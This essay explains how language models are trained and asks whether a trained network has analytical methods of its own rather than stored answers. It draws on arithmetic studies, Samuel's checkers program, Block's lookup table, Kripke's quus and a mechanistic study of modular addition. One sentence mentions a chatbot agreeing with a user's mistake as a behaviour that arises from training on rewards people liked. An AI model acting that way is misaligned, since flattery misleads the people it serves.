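# Whether an AI system can have analytical methods of its own, and how pretrained capability differs from programmed capability

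## How a language model is built and what its designers write

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models, as do the systems that now write software and attempt research mathematics. Engineers write the program that trains the model, but they do not write the procedures the finished model uses to add two numbers, find a bug or prove a lemma. Those procedures form during training, and Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, acknowledges in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that its own developers do not at first understand them.

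To make progress on whether an AI system can have analytical methods of its own, we need to know which parts of the system its designers write. They write an explicit specification, which consists of the architecture, the training objective, the selection of data, the rewards and the instructions. An optimiser, which is an ordinary algorithm for adjusting numbers until a score improves, then sets the values of the numbers the model uses to compute its output.

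### The architecture and its random starting weights

*microgpt*, a February 2026 guide by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, walks through the whole process in 200 lines of Python. The program trains a tiny language model on about 32,000 first names and then generates new names. Commercial models are far larger and more heavily engineered, but Karpathy says the core algorithm is the same.

The program first turns text into numbers. Each letter of the alphabet gets one, and so does a marker for the beginning and end of a name, which makes 27 tokens. (Large models use chunks of several characters as tokens, with a vocabulary of around 100,000.) The architecture is the fixed sequence of arithmetic operations that turns the tokens so far into a prediction. Karpathy uses a small transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. The program looks up a short list of numbers for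 each token. An operation called attention compares the current position with the earlier ones and mixes in information from those that match best. A second operation then transforms the result at each position separately. The program then computes 27 scores, one for each possible next token, and a standard formula converts them into probabilities that add up to one. A large model repeats attention and the operation after it a hundred times or more.

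The programmer decides that attention compares positions, but the weights determine what it compares them for. Weights are the numbers by which the operations multiply their inputs. Karpathy's model has 4,192 of them, GPT-2 (a well-known OpenAI model from 2019) had 1.6 billion, and modern large models have hundreds of billions. The designers specify how many weights there are and where each one goes. For the starting values, they write only a rule that draws each weight at random from a bell curve centred on zero. With these starting values, Karpathy's model predicts about as well as guessing evenly among its 27 tokens.

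### Pretraining

Pretraining turns the random network into a useful one by having it predict the next token, over and over, in a large body of text. The program takes a document, runs the network on it, and scores each prediction with a loss, a number that is low when the prediction was good. If $p$ is the probability that the network gave to the token that really came next, the loss is

$$-\ln p.$$

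Suppose the text is "The capital of France is Paris" and the network, given the first five words, assigns "Paris" a probability of 0.25. The loss at that point is 1.39 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). If the probability were 0.5, the loss would be 0.69. The loss is zero when the probability is 1 and very large when the probability is close to zero. It depends only on the probability, so a given probability produces the same loss whether the network memorised the sentence or inferred the answer.

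The program then calculates, for each weight, how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that weight increased slightly. The list of these slopes is the gradient. Backpropagation finds all of them in one pass by working backwards from the loss through every operation. Karpathy illustrates a slope with a simple sum. If the loss were $ab + a$, with $a = 2$ and $b = 3$, its slope with respect to $a$ would be 4, so raising $a$ by 0.001 would raise the loss by about 0.004. The optimiser would therefore lower $a$ slightly to reduce the loss. In the network, it adjusts every weight slightly in whichever direction lowers the loss, and "Paris" becomes slightly more probable after those five words. This completes one gradient step, and the program moves on to the next document.

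Each training step changes the network very little, and training consists of many steps. Karpathy's script takes 1,000 steps in about a minute on a laptop, and the average loss falls from 3.3 to around 2.37. A loss of 3.3 is equivalent to guessing evenly among 27 tokens, and a loss of 2.37 to guessing evenly among roughly eleven. After those steps, the network produces plausible names, such as "karai" and "vialan".

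At full scale, the same loop runs over far more text. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an openly documented model, describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The model then trains on 100 billion tokens of specialised data, in a phase called mid-training, and on another 50 or 100 billion, depending on its size, to extend it to long documents. In mid-training, a model usually still learns to predict the next token, but from different data. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, describe this phase as a bridge between broad web text and the narrower tasks that come later.

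At this stage, people write one line for the loss, choose some settings for the optimiser and, most importantly, select the data: which web pages, books and code to include, how to filter them and in what proportions to mix them. The optimiser determines the value of every weight. The result is a base model, which is a language model that has been pretrained but not trained further. A base model completes documents, so when given a question, it may answer or it may continue with more questions, because many web pages contain lists of questions.

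### Post-training

Engineers turn the base model into an assistant by post-training, a name for all the training that comes after pretraining. It usually opens with fine-tuning on examples. People collect questions with good answers, some written by hand and some generated by other models, and go on training on those. Karpathy remarks that algorithmically nothing changes: the curated conversations simply take the place of the web pages. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) writes the loss for a question $x$ and an example answer $y$ as

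$$-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$ and $y_t$ is the answer's $t$-th token. This is the pretraining loss again, added up over the tokens of the answer. The designers have now specified what a good answer looks like. They have still written nothing about how to compute one.

Reinforcement learning changes where the text comes from. The model generates its own answers, something scores them, and the optimiser adjusts the weights to make the expected score as high as possible:

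$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x, y)\,].$$

Here $r$ is the reward, which the designers choose. According to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), the reward in reinforcement learning from human feedback usually comes from a second model trained on people's rankings of answers. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses an automatic check instead. For a mathematics problem, the check compares the final answer with the known one, and for a programming task, it runs the code against tests.

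Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times and reaches the correct answer twice. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average reward is 0.25. A common scheme scores each attempt by its difference from that average, so the two correct attempts get 0.75 and the other six get -0.25. The optimiser then makes the tokens in the correct attempts more probable and those in the other attempts less probable. People wrote only the problem and the check; the model generated the steps in between. If the check covers only the final answer, the optimiser also reinforces any detours or lucky mistakes that led to a correct one. Whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) gives a model abilities that its base model lacked is disputed, as Zhang and colleagues note at the start of their paper.

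The number and order of the stages vary. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) puts RLVR last. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) lists an extra stage between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, called direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of answers with one marked as better. DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that made this style of training famous, repeated both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), its developers fine-tuned it on a small set of curated reasoning examples, applied reinforcement learning, fine-tuned it again on the best of its own outputs, and applied reinforcement learning once more. The second round of fine-tuning matters for questions of authorship because the model itself produced the examples, and people built only the filter that selected them.

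heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article about the international scientific assessment of that name, reports that improvements in capability increasingly depend on post-training, the refinements made after the main training.

### The prompt and the harness

Once training ends, the weights stay fixed. To produce a reply, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, the software picks one according to those probabilities and appends it to the text, and the process repeats. The developer's standing instructions, the user's message and the reply are all tokens in a single sequence, which the model continues much as Karpathy's small network continues a name.

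A prompt is an odd part of the specification. A developer who writes "check your result before answering" has stated explicitly what should happen, but has not written a function that does the checking. What the model does in response depends on weights that the optimiser set months earlier.

A language model runs inside a harness, ordinary software that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. When the model outputs a request for a calculator in an agreed format, the harness runs the calculation and pastes the result into the text. Willison (2026), in *Andrej Karpathy talks about "Claws"*, quotes Karpathy on a new layer of such software that takes scheduling, tool calls and a kind of persistence further than earlier agents did. One example, NanoClaw, has a core engine of about 4,000 lines, and a person can read them and say what each one does. If a system multiplies two long numbers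 correctly because its harness passed them to a calculator, people wrote the multiplication procedure, and training supplied only the tendency to request it.

### How short code yields abilities that appear nowhere in it

The training code is short even for useful models. The documentation of *nanoGPT*, another of Karpathy's projects, describes a training loop of about 300 lines and a model definition of about 300 more, which together reproduce the smallest version of GPT-2. His later project nanochat covers every stage from tokenizer to chat window in around 8,000 lines. None of this code contains a rule of English grammar. Willison (2025), in *nanochat*, reports that four hours on rented hardware, costing about $100, produce a model that can hold a conversation.

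The code sets up a search, and the data determine what the search finds. Karpathy points out that if you replace the file of first names with one of city names or short poems, the model will produce those instead, without any other change to the program. Because the ability changes while the code stays the same, the ability cannot have been in the code.

A network trained on names learns modest patterns, such as that names often start with a consonant and that "q" tends to go with "u". But large models train on text from nearly everything people do in writing, including sums with their answers, translations beside their originals and programs beside their output. Anything that helps to predict this text lowers the loss. A network could store the answer to every sum of two two-digit numbers, because there are only 8,100 ordered pairs. For ten-digit numbers there are about 81 billion billion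 pairs, far too many for any network to store. So where text contains long sums, weights that carry out some sort of calculation will predict it better than weights that hold a table, and the gradient leads towards them if it can. Anthropic observes that nobody gave Claude an algorithm for arithmetic, yet it can add 36 and 59 without writing out any steps.

This argument shows why training can produce a calculation, but it does not show that training has produced a good one. The loss is an average over the training text, so a rough shortcut that works on common cases may reduce it almost as much as a general procedure would.

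### Why nobody can read the weights as instructions

Developers of open models publish their weights for anyone to download, but reading them does not settle the matter. The file contains billions of numbers, and none of them means anything alone. The effect of a weight depends on the input and on all the other weights through which the signal passes. In a payment program, by contrast, the programming language fixes the meaning of a line that refuses a transfer when the balance is too low.

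OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) gives two reasons why this tangle is hard to undo. Each neuron (a small unit of the network that adds up its inputs and passes on a result) connects to thousands of others, and most neurons seem to serve many unrelated functions at once. An engineer therefore cannot open the file and find the part that does addition. Ordinary training does not encourage a tidier structure, because the loss scores only the network's predictions. The technical paper behind the post, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), states that "we still understand very little about how they work", referring to neural networks in general.

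As Karpathy insists, his 200 lines of code contain the full mechanism of a language model. Every multiplication is known, and anyone can repeat it. But the same lines describe both a network that produces names and one that produces poems, so they cannot explain what one does that the other does not. That difference lies in the weights, which researchers can only partly describe as a procedure. In early 2025 Anthropic estimated that producing such a partial description took a few hours of human effort for a prompt of some tens of words, and even then its tools captured only a fraction of the computation.

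Reading the code or glancing at the weights leaves three questions open. Does a trained system have methods, meaning procedures that produce answers across a whole class of problems, including unfamiliar ones, or does it have a very large stock of remembered answers and shortcuts? If it has methods, are any of them new, or had people already written them all down in the training data? And can a method be the system's own when people chose the data, the rewards and the prompt?

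## Programmed and pretrained capability told apart

A programmed capability is one whose procedure people wrote as explicit instructions. A pretrained capability is one that a network acquired by being fitted to a large body of data, without anyone writing the procedure. The distinction depends on how the procedure came about, not on the task. If engineers choose training data so that a model will learn to add, addition is still not a programmed capability, because they did not write the procedure the model uses.

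The two usually differ on five points:

| | Programmed capability | Pretrained capability |
|---|---|---|
| Where the procedure sits | In lines of code that a person can read | Spread over many weights that mean nothing singly |
| Who could have described it beforehand | The programmer, who had to | Possibly nobody, even where people know some procedure for the task |
| How people change it | They edit a line | They train the network further, on other data or rewards |
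| What guarantee it permits | A proof from the code, covering every input of a stated kind | An error rate, estimated from a sample of inputs |
| How it fails outside the expected range | It stops or gives a wrong answer, for a reason someone can find in the code | It usually still gives an answer, and only testing shows how good the answer is |

Addition is a good test case because people know a complete procedure for it and networks can also learn it from examples.

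### Column addition, written and learned

Schoolchildren add long numbers in columns from right to left and carry a one whenever a column reaches ten. In the programming language Python, this takes ten lines:

```python
def add(a, b):
    width = max(len(a), len(b))
    a, b = a.zfill(width), b.zfill(width)
    carry, answer = 0, ""
    for i in reversed(range(width)):
        total = int(a[i]) + int(b[i]) + carry
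        answer = str(total % 10) + answer
        carry = total // 10
    if carry: answer = "1" + answer
    return answer
```

The third line pads the shorter number with zeros. The loop then adds one column at a time. `total % 10` is the digit to write down, and `total // 10` is the carry. For 478 and 256, the columns come to 14, 13 and 7, so the program writes 4, 3 and 7 from right to left and returns 734.

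We can prove that this always works. Suppose the loop has dealt with the last $k$ columns. Let $a_k$ and $b_k$ be the numbers formed by the last $k$ digits of the inputs, $r$ the answer so far and $c$ the carry. The claim is that

$$r + 10^k c = a_k + b_k.$$

At the start, both sides are zero. If the next column has digits $x$ and $y$, the program writes a digit $d$ and a new carry $c'$ with $d + 10c' = x + y + c$. So

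$$(r + 10^k d) + 10^{k+1} c' = r + 10^k (x + y + c) = (a_k + 10^k x) + (b_k + 10^k y),$$

which is the same claim for $k+1$ columns. The proof holds for numbers of ten digits or ten thousand, as long as Python and the computer work properly.

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, trained several small language models on sums and counted an answer as correct only if every digit was right. Llama-3.2-1B, trained on numbers of up to 15 digits, got 94.44% of sums right within that range. On numbers one or two digits longer it got 0.10%, and on numbers three or four digits longer it got none. Lucie-7B, trained on up to 30 digits, fell from 98.6% to 13.6% and then to 2.3%. The column procedure is the same for the sixteenth digit as for the fifteenth, so these models had not learned it in usable form. Barman and colleagues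 caution that a model may also fail because it represents long numerals badly.

This sharp drop depends partly on how the model answers. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning is a Policy Improvement Operator* (2023), models that gave the sum directly also did poorly on longer numbers, but models that wrote out the intermediate steps were almost perfect on numbers one digit longer than any in training.

A learned adder carries a weaker guarantee than a programmed one, even if it makes no mistakes in testing. Papailiopoulos runs a public contest to build the smallest transformer that can add two ten-digit numbers. The smallest trained entry on an April 2026 copy of the leaderboard has 62 adjustable numbers and passed all 10,000 random tests. This result lets us be 95% confident that its error rate on random pairs is below about 3 in 10,000. But there are $10^{20}$ possible pairs, so that bound allows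 up to about $3 \times 10^{16}$ wrong answers. The adder may well make no errors at all, but someone would have to analyse its 62 adjustable numbers to show that.

A reader can also check the code for properties that a model may lack. The sixth line treats `a` and `b` alike, so their order cannot matter. In *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) found that for about a fifth of 50,000 pairs, some of the smaller Llama and Qwen models got $A + B$ right and $B + A$ wrong in at least half of ten attempts. Many models also became less accurate between four and six digits, then more accurate between eight and ten. That recovery is hard to explain if a model applies one procedure column by column, because longer numbers would give it more chances to make a mistake.

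### The same sums in another number format

If someone types 1,250 instead of 1250, the ten-line program stops with an error at the comma. Adding a line that deletes commas fixes this. The program accepts digits in Devanagari, the script of Hindi, because Python's `int` accepts the decimal digits of many scripts, but it stops with an error at the Chinese numeral 一. If the numbers are in base eight, the program returns 8 for 7 + 1 instead of 10 and gives no warning, so programmed capabilities can also fail silently. But anyone who reads the seventh and eighth lines can see why, and changing 10 to 8 in both fixes the fault for every input.

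Large language models handle commas in numbers well, and some do slightly better with them than without, but they have trouble calculating with digits from other scripts. In *1,729 vs. १७२९*, Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) gave four large models 336 calculations, first in ordinary digits and then in 20 other scripts. Accuracy fell by about 66 to 87% on average. The models could calculate in ordinary digits, and they could mostly read the other scripts. When asked only to convert numerals into ordinary ones, their average accuracy ranged from 77% for Llama 3.3 to 92% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But they could not reliably calculate with the digits they could read, although a table in the prompt matching each digit to its ordinary form recovered part of the loss.

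Punctuation also affected accuracy. When Reddy and colleagues asked for answers in the same format as the question, the models did worst with the common European style that writes 922.436,38 for 922,436.38. In samples of widely used training data, a substantial share of numbers grouped by dots were internet addresses, and the researchers suspect that this confused the models. A programmer debugging an addition procedure would not think to look for such a cause. Two worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy by 20 to 60%. The study left out step-by-step reasoning and tools, which assistants now use routinely, so it probably understates what a current product would score.

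Yan and colleagues went further and replaced the ten digits with arbitrary letters. The models' accuracy at addition fell from as high as 99.8% to 7.5% or less. The ten-line program would stop at the first letter, but adding one line to translate letters into digits would fix it completely. The models were harder to fix. Stating the rules of addition in the prompt lowered their accuracy by 29.49%, and further training on ordinary sums improved their scores on those sums but helped little with letters.

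People can also write part of the procedure and let the model learn the rest in training. Barman and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B to add numbers of up to 20 digits. In one version they labelled each digit with its column, but they never supplied a rule for carrying. When tested on longer numbers, the model got no sums right without the labels. With them, it got 72.85% right when the numbers had one or two extra digits and 34.20% when they had three or four.

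### Written search with learned judgement

This division of labour is as old as machine learning. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel (1959) reported that a computer could learn to beat the person who wrote its program after eight or ten hours of play. He and the mathematician Norbert Wiener disputed the meaning of this result the following year.

Samuel wrote the search himself. The program lists the possible moves, the possible replies and so on, usually at least three moves deep and further where a capture is pending. It scores the positions at the end and works backwards, on the assumption that the machine will choose the highest score at each of its turns and the opponent the lowest. The score is a weighted sum,

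$$\text{score} = w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + \dots + w_n f_n,$$

where each $f$ measures some feature of the board. Samuel wrote the features as well, 38 of them besides the count of pieces, but the program selected the 16 it used at any one time and set the sign and size of their weights. After each move, it compared the score it had given an earlier position with the score that looking ahead now produced, and shifted the weights to narrow the gap.

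The learned part of this program is easy to read, because each weight multiplies a feature that a person defined. Samuel also set the goal himself, by fixing the sign of the weight for piece advantage. He pointed out that with the opposite sign the program would play to give its pieces away, and learning would only make it better at that. He knew of another approach, training a randomly connected network by reward and punishment. He thought this might one day produce general-purpose learning machines but was far from practical use. His own approach needed new programming for every new task.

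AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017 for chess, shogi and Go, kept the programmer-written search but dropped the programmer-written features. Its programmers supplied the rules of each game and a tree search. In place of Samuel's weighted sum, a neural network takes in the position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. The search chooses which line of play to examine next based on the results so far, the network's move probabilities, and how seldom it has tried each move. The network's weights were learned from games the program played against itself, without pretraining on existing data, but they are as hard to read as those of a language model. AlphaZero has no list of features that a player could go through and object to, as a checkers player could with Samuel's.

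The learned part of AlphaEvolve, a 2025 Google DeepMind system, is a language model that writes code. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a programmer first supplies instructions, starting code and an evaluator, which is a program that scores other programs. The system then puts earlier programs from a database into prompts, and the language model proposes changes. Ordinary software compiles and scores the results. Following written rules, it returns only the best correct programs to the database and keeps the collection varied. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this loop to natural selection, with the model supplying the mutations and the evaluator determining fitness.

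People make many decisions here, both at the start and later. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the hidden constraints and the scoring that would steer AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions.

AlphaEvolve's output fits neither definition. No person wrote it, so it is not programmed in the sense used here, and it did not form inside a network's weights, so it is not pretrained either. It still has most of the practical advantages of a programmed capability, because it is a program that people can read, edit and perhaps prove correct. A model that only answers questions lacks these advantages, even when it has tools. In *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (2025), access to tools raised the accuracy of GPT-5-Thinking from 47% to 79% on one task, but the model still returned answers to individual cases rather than a rule that anyone could run on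 the next one.

A chat model that calls a calculator is a simpler mixture of pretrained and programmed capability. The calculator guarantees a correct result only for the numbers it receives. *Limitations of Language Models in Arithmetic and Symbolic Induction* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2022) found that models which could call ready-made programs still did not solve addition completely. The models of that time also made mistakes when copying long or repetitive strings of symbols. Current models are much better, but if one drops a zero when passing a number to the calculator, it will get back the correct sum of the wrong numbers.

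### Weights that people wrote

People can write weights too, although the weights discussed so far were learned. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that translates a program into the weights of a transformer. The programmer writes in RASP, a small language designed to match what transformers can do. Instructions that change each position separately become weights for the operation a transformer applies at each position, and instructions that gather information from other positions become weights for attention.

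One of their programs computes, at each point in a string, the share of letters so far that are "x". For "xacx" the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The compiled network has four layers, two of which do nothing. Of the other two, the first marks each letter 1 if it is an "x" and 0 otherwise, and the second uses attention to average those marks over the letters so far. The network carries 14 numbers at each position. Twelve encode the input, one holds the mark and one holds the answer. Another program sorts a list by counting how many numbers are smaller than each one and using that count as its new position.

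These networks run exactly as trained ones do, but a person wrote every step of the procedure. This may not be apparent from the weights. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes later versions whose weights are distributed like those that gradient descent produces. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) describes the reverse conversion, from network to program. Friedman and colleagues trained a specially constrained transformer on data and then converted it into a readable program that nobody had written.

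The addition contest has a category for networks whose weights people calculate instead of train. The leading entry in that category uses 10 parameters, compared with 62 for the best trained network. Papailiopoulos attributes the gap to the fact that hand-coded weights only have to exist, while gradient descent must also be able to find trained ones. Several builders of hand-coded entries list AI coding tools such as Codex as collaborators, so those entries may not be entirely human work.

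Whether a capability is programmed therefore depends on where its procedure came from, not on the kind of file that holds it. The five points in the table are good evidence of that origin in ordinary systems, but they can fail to match it.

### Prompts and constitutions

Developers also write to their models in plain language. A system prompt is text that the developer places before every conversation. A constitution is a longer document of principles, such as the one Anthropic has written for Claude and uses in training. Writing such texts can resemble programming in English, because people choose every word and may even set out a complete procedure.

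Programmed and pretrained capabilities differ in what carries out the instructions. The Python interpreter executes a given line the same way every time, following rules its developers wrote, whereas a model's response to a prompt depends on its weights. Barman and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct whether all the numbers in a sequence were positive. In one condition, they spelled out the procedure: assume the answer is yes, go through the sequence from left to right, and switch to no at the first counterexample. This improved accuracy on short and medium sequences, but accuracy still collapsed on longer ones. The Python expression `all(x > 0 for x in numbers)` performs the same check on a sequence of any length.

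A prompt resembles code in that someone can edit a sentence and see the effect at once, but it resembles training in that only testing shows what the effect is. A capable model may follow a simple instruction so dependably that the difference from code hardly matters in practice. A constitution that developers use in training affects the model less directly. It helps determine which answers the optimiser reinforces, so editing it doesn't change the weights until the next round of training.

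### When "it was programmed to do that" is true

The text a language model produces is usually a result of training, although people often explain a chatbot's behaviour by saying that it was programmed that way. If the model gets a sum wrong or agrees with a user's mistake, no programmer wrote a line of code telling it to, so the developers can't fix the problem by deleting one. They may still have caused the behaviour through training, for instance by rewarding answers that people liked, and they may be to blame for it even if the result surprised them.

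The explanation is often true of the software around the model. A filter may block every reply that contains a listed phrase, a routing rule may send every uploaded spreadsheet to a particular tool, and the harness may insert today's date or a fixed instruction into each conversation. In these cases an engineer can point to the rule and change it. But people may have programmed only part of the behaviour. Many filters use a classifier that learned in training to judge how harmful a reply is, and people set only the threshold for blocking it. Similarly, if a fixed instruction tells the model to answer in French, people programmed the software to insert that instruction, but the model's ability to write French came from training.

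It therefore makes little sense to ask whether a whole AI system is programmed or pretrained. The question has a clearer answer for each component, though the answer is often a matter of degree. Samuel, for example, wrote the features in his scoring formula, but the program learned their weights. Barman and colleagues labelled the columns and let the model learn carrying in training.

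## What it takes to have a method rather than a store of answers

*Psychologism and Behaviorism*, a 1981 paper by the philosopher Ned Block, argues that no pattern of outward behaviour is enough for intelligence. It opposes a view that grew out of the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine for a fixed time, say an hour, and tries to tell which is which. According to this view, a system is intelligent in conversation if it can reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. Block imagined a machine that does this by looking up every reply.

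Block imagined a machine whose makers list every possible hour-long conversation in which one party comes across as sensible, and record the list on tape. Each time the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with everything said so far, picks one at random and types its next line. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, quotes Block's verdict that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", and that any intelligence it shows belongs to its programmers. Block only needed the machine to be possible in principle. Nobody could build it, because even if the judge had only 100 remarks to choose from at each of 50 turns, the conversation could go $10^{100}$ ways.

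Having a method requires less than being intelligent, and the example bears on it more directly. If the judge asks the machine for 347 + 702, it finds the reply on the tape by the same search it would use for a question about the weather, so it gives the right sum without adding. Correct answers alone, however many, therefore cannot show that a system has a method for producing them.

Not everyone accepts Block's conclusion. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to him, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes. McDermott goes further. Suppose scientists had a program that modelled a human mind. Programmers often speed up a calculation by storing its results in a table, and in principle someone could use this technique to convert the whole program into Block's table automatically, without anyone thinking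 up the replies. McDermott concludes that we should grant the table whatever mental states we would grant the program.

Even if he is right about minds, his argument implies that the method was used to make the table. A table of correct sums has to come from something that can add, so the adding was done before the conversation began, and the machine that reads the table does not repeat it. The difference between adding and looking up sums would show if the judge kept typing after the hour was up, because the table would run out. McDermott himself points out that the argument depends on a fixed time limit.

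### Signs of a method

A method is usually much smaller than the list of answers it replaces. McDermott reports that Dowe and Hajek proposed adding a size requirement to the Turing test, so that a program would pass only if it was of reasonable size and therefore compressed its information about the world. The ten lines of Python for column addition easily meet this requirement. But a small program can also be a bad one, and a large network may contain a compact procedure along with much unused capacity.

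A method should also give correct answers in cases the system has never met. Machine learning researchers usually test for this by holding back part of the data and checking the trained network on it. This test would not reveal that Block's machine only looks up answers, because by assumption its tape already covers every case. The test can also make a system look better than it is when the new cases are too much like the old ones. The models that Barman and colleagues trained on sums did well on new sums of familiar length and failed on longer ones.

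The most direct evidence of a method comes from the intermediate steps. Adding 478 and 256 in columns produces a carry of 1 from the units column. Changing that carry to 0 during the calculation would change the answer from 734 to 724, so the carry is part of what causes the answer. If a system contained a number that matched the carry but never used it, changing that number would make no difference.

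The neuroscientist David Marr gave this distinction its standard vocabulary in his book *Vision* (1982). He separated what a system computes from how it computes it, which includes how it represents the problem and what steps it applies. He also separated both from the hardware that carries out the steps. For example, two cash registers both compute sums even if one adds in decimal and the other in binary. Test scores measure what a system computes, but whether it has a method depends on how it computes it.

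The method also doesn't have to resemble ours. Block imagined Martians who behave just as we do but whose psychological mechanisms differ from ours, as if another engineer had designed them. One designer might have a machine draw inferences directly from English sentences, while another might have it translate them into a logical language first. Block thought it would be crude chauvinism to deny that the Martians were intelligent. By the same reasoning, a network can have a method for addition even if it doesn't carry digits as we do.

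### Many rules fit the same answers

The philosopher Saul Kripke raised a harder problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose someone has only added numbers below 57. Kripke defines an operation called "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. All their past sums fit both plus and quus. When asked for 68 + 57, they say 125, but nothing in their past answers shows that they were following the rule for plus all along. More examples do not help, because someone can always define a new quus with a higher threshold.

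But with a machine, we can look beyond its answers to causal evidence about its mechanism, which narrows the range of rules it could be following. A device that computes quus has to treat numbers above the threshold differently, so something inside it must respond to the threshold. If we find the parts that produce the answer, and they handle 68 just as they handle 41, we have good reason to reject quus.

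Kripke anticipated appeals to machines, arguing that a real machine is finite and can break down, and that its physical workings do not settle which of its outputs count as mistakes. This is a serious objection if we want to know what a person means by "plus", or which answer they ought to give. But the question about methods is only what steps a system takes to reach the answers it does give, and we can investigate that by examining its internal workings.

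### Addition on a clock face

Researchers have done this most thoroughly for addition modulo a number $p$, which means adding and then keeping only the remainder after dividing by $p$. On a clock, where $p = 12$, three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock, because 13 divided by 12 leaves a remainder of 1.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer on addition modulo 113. There are only 12,769 possible pairs of inputs, so they could test every one and rule out a quus-like function that matches addition only on the tested cases. But a complete set of correct answers could still come from either a stored table or a calculation. The network had over 200,000 weights, far more than the number of pairs, so its size did not force it to find a compact procedure. It also received each number as an arbitrary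 symbol, with no indication that 5 comes after 4.

They trained it on 30% of the pairs, about 3,800, and kept the rest for testing. The network soon memorised all its training pairs, but its accuracy on the others stayed low. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late jump from memorising to generalising "grokking".

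By then the network was using trigonometry. It placed the numbers around a circle, so that adding two numbers became adding two angles. For a whole number $k$, called a frequency, the number $a$ sits at the angle $2\pi k a/p$. With $p = 7$ and $k = 1$, consecutive numbers are 51.4° apart. With $k = 2$ they are 102.9° apart, and the sequence goes round the circle twice.

The network's first weights turn each number into the cosine and sine of its angle. Its middle layers then combine the two angles, $u$ and $v$, using formulas familiar from school:

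$$\cos(u+v) = \cos u \cos v - \sin u \sin v,$$
$$\sin(u+v) = \sin u \cos v + \cos u \sin v.$$

To add 5 and 4 modulo 7 with frequency 1, we start with their angles, 257.1° and 205.7°. The cosines are -0.22 and -0.90, and the sines are -0.97 and -0.43. The first formula gives 0.20 - 0.42 = -0.22 and the second gives 0.97. These are the cosine and sine of 102.9°, the angle for 2.

The last weights compare this result with every possible answer $c$. Each candidate gets the score

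$$S(c) = \sum_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}\right).$$

For the right answer, $a+b-c$ is a multiple of $p$, so every cosine equals 1. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, frequencies 1 and 2 give these scores:

| Candidate $c$ | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | -0.22 | -0.90 | -1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | -0.22 | 0.40 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | -0.22 | 0.40 |
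| 4 | -0.22 | -0.90 | -1.12 |
| 5 | -0.90 | 0.62 | -0.28 |
| 6 | -0.90 | 0.62 | -0.28 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer, 2, scores 1.00, and its nearest rivals, 1 and 3, score 0.62. The second frequency puts 1 and 3 further round the circle from 2, so the total scores become 2.00 and 0.40. The extra frequencies matter far more in a network that works modulo 113, because a single frequency would give the right answer 1.000 and its nearest rivals 0.998. The network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed relied on five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

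Nobody had put sines, cosines or a circle into the training program. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports the same method in recurrent networks, an older design that reads its inputs one at a time. Whether a network has such a procedure is a separate question from whether the procedure is new.

### How ablation tested the explanation

Some of the evidence came from measuring the network without changing it. If its middle layers use the formula for $\cos(u+v)$, the two products must have weights of equal size and opposite sign. Nanda and colleagues measured weights of 44.8 and -44.8 at frequency 41, and 44.6 and -43.6 at frequency 14. A weighted sum of five cosines, one per frequency, accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's final scores.

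Such patterns could still be a by-product of some other calculation. Ablation tests this by removing or overwriting part of a network and recording how its output changes. When the researchers removed any one of the five frequencies from the final scores, the loss rose sharply. Removing all five reduced the network's performance to chance. When they removed everything except the five, the loss fell by 70%, so the rest of the signal had been making the predictions worse.

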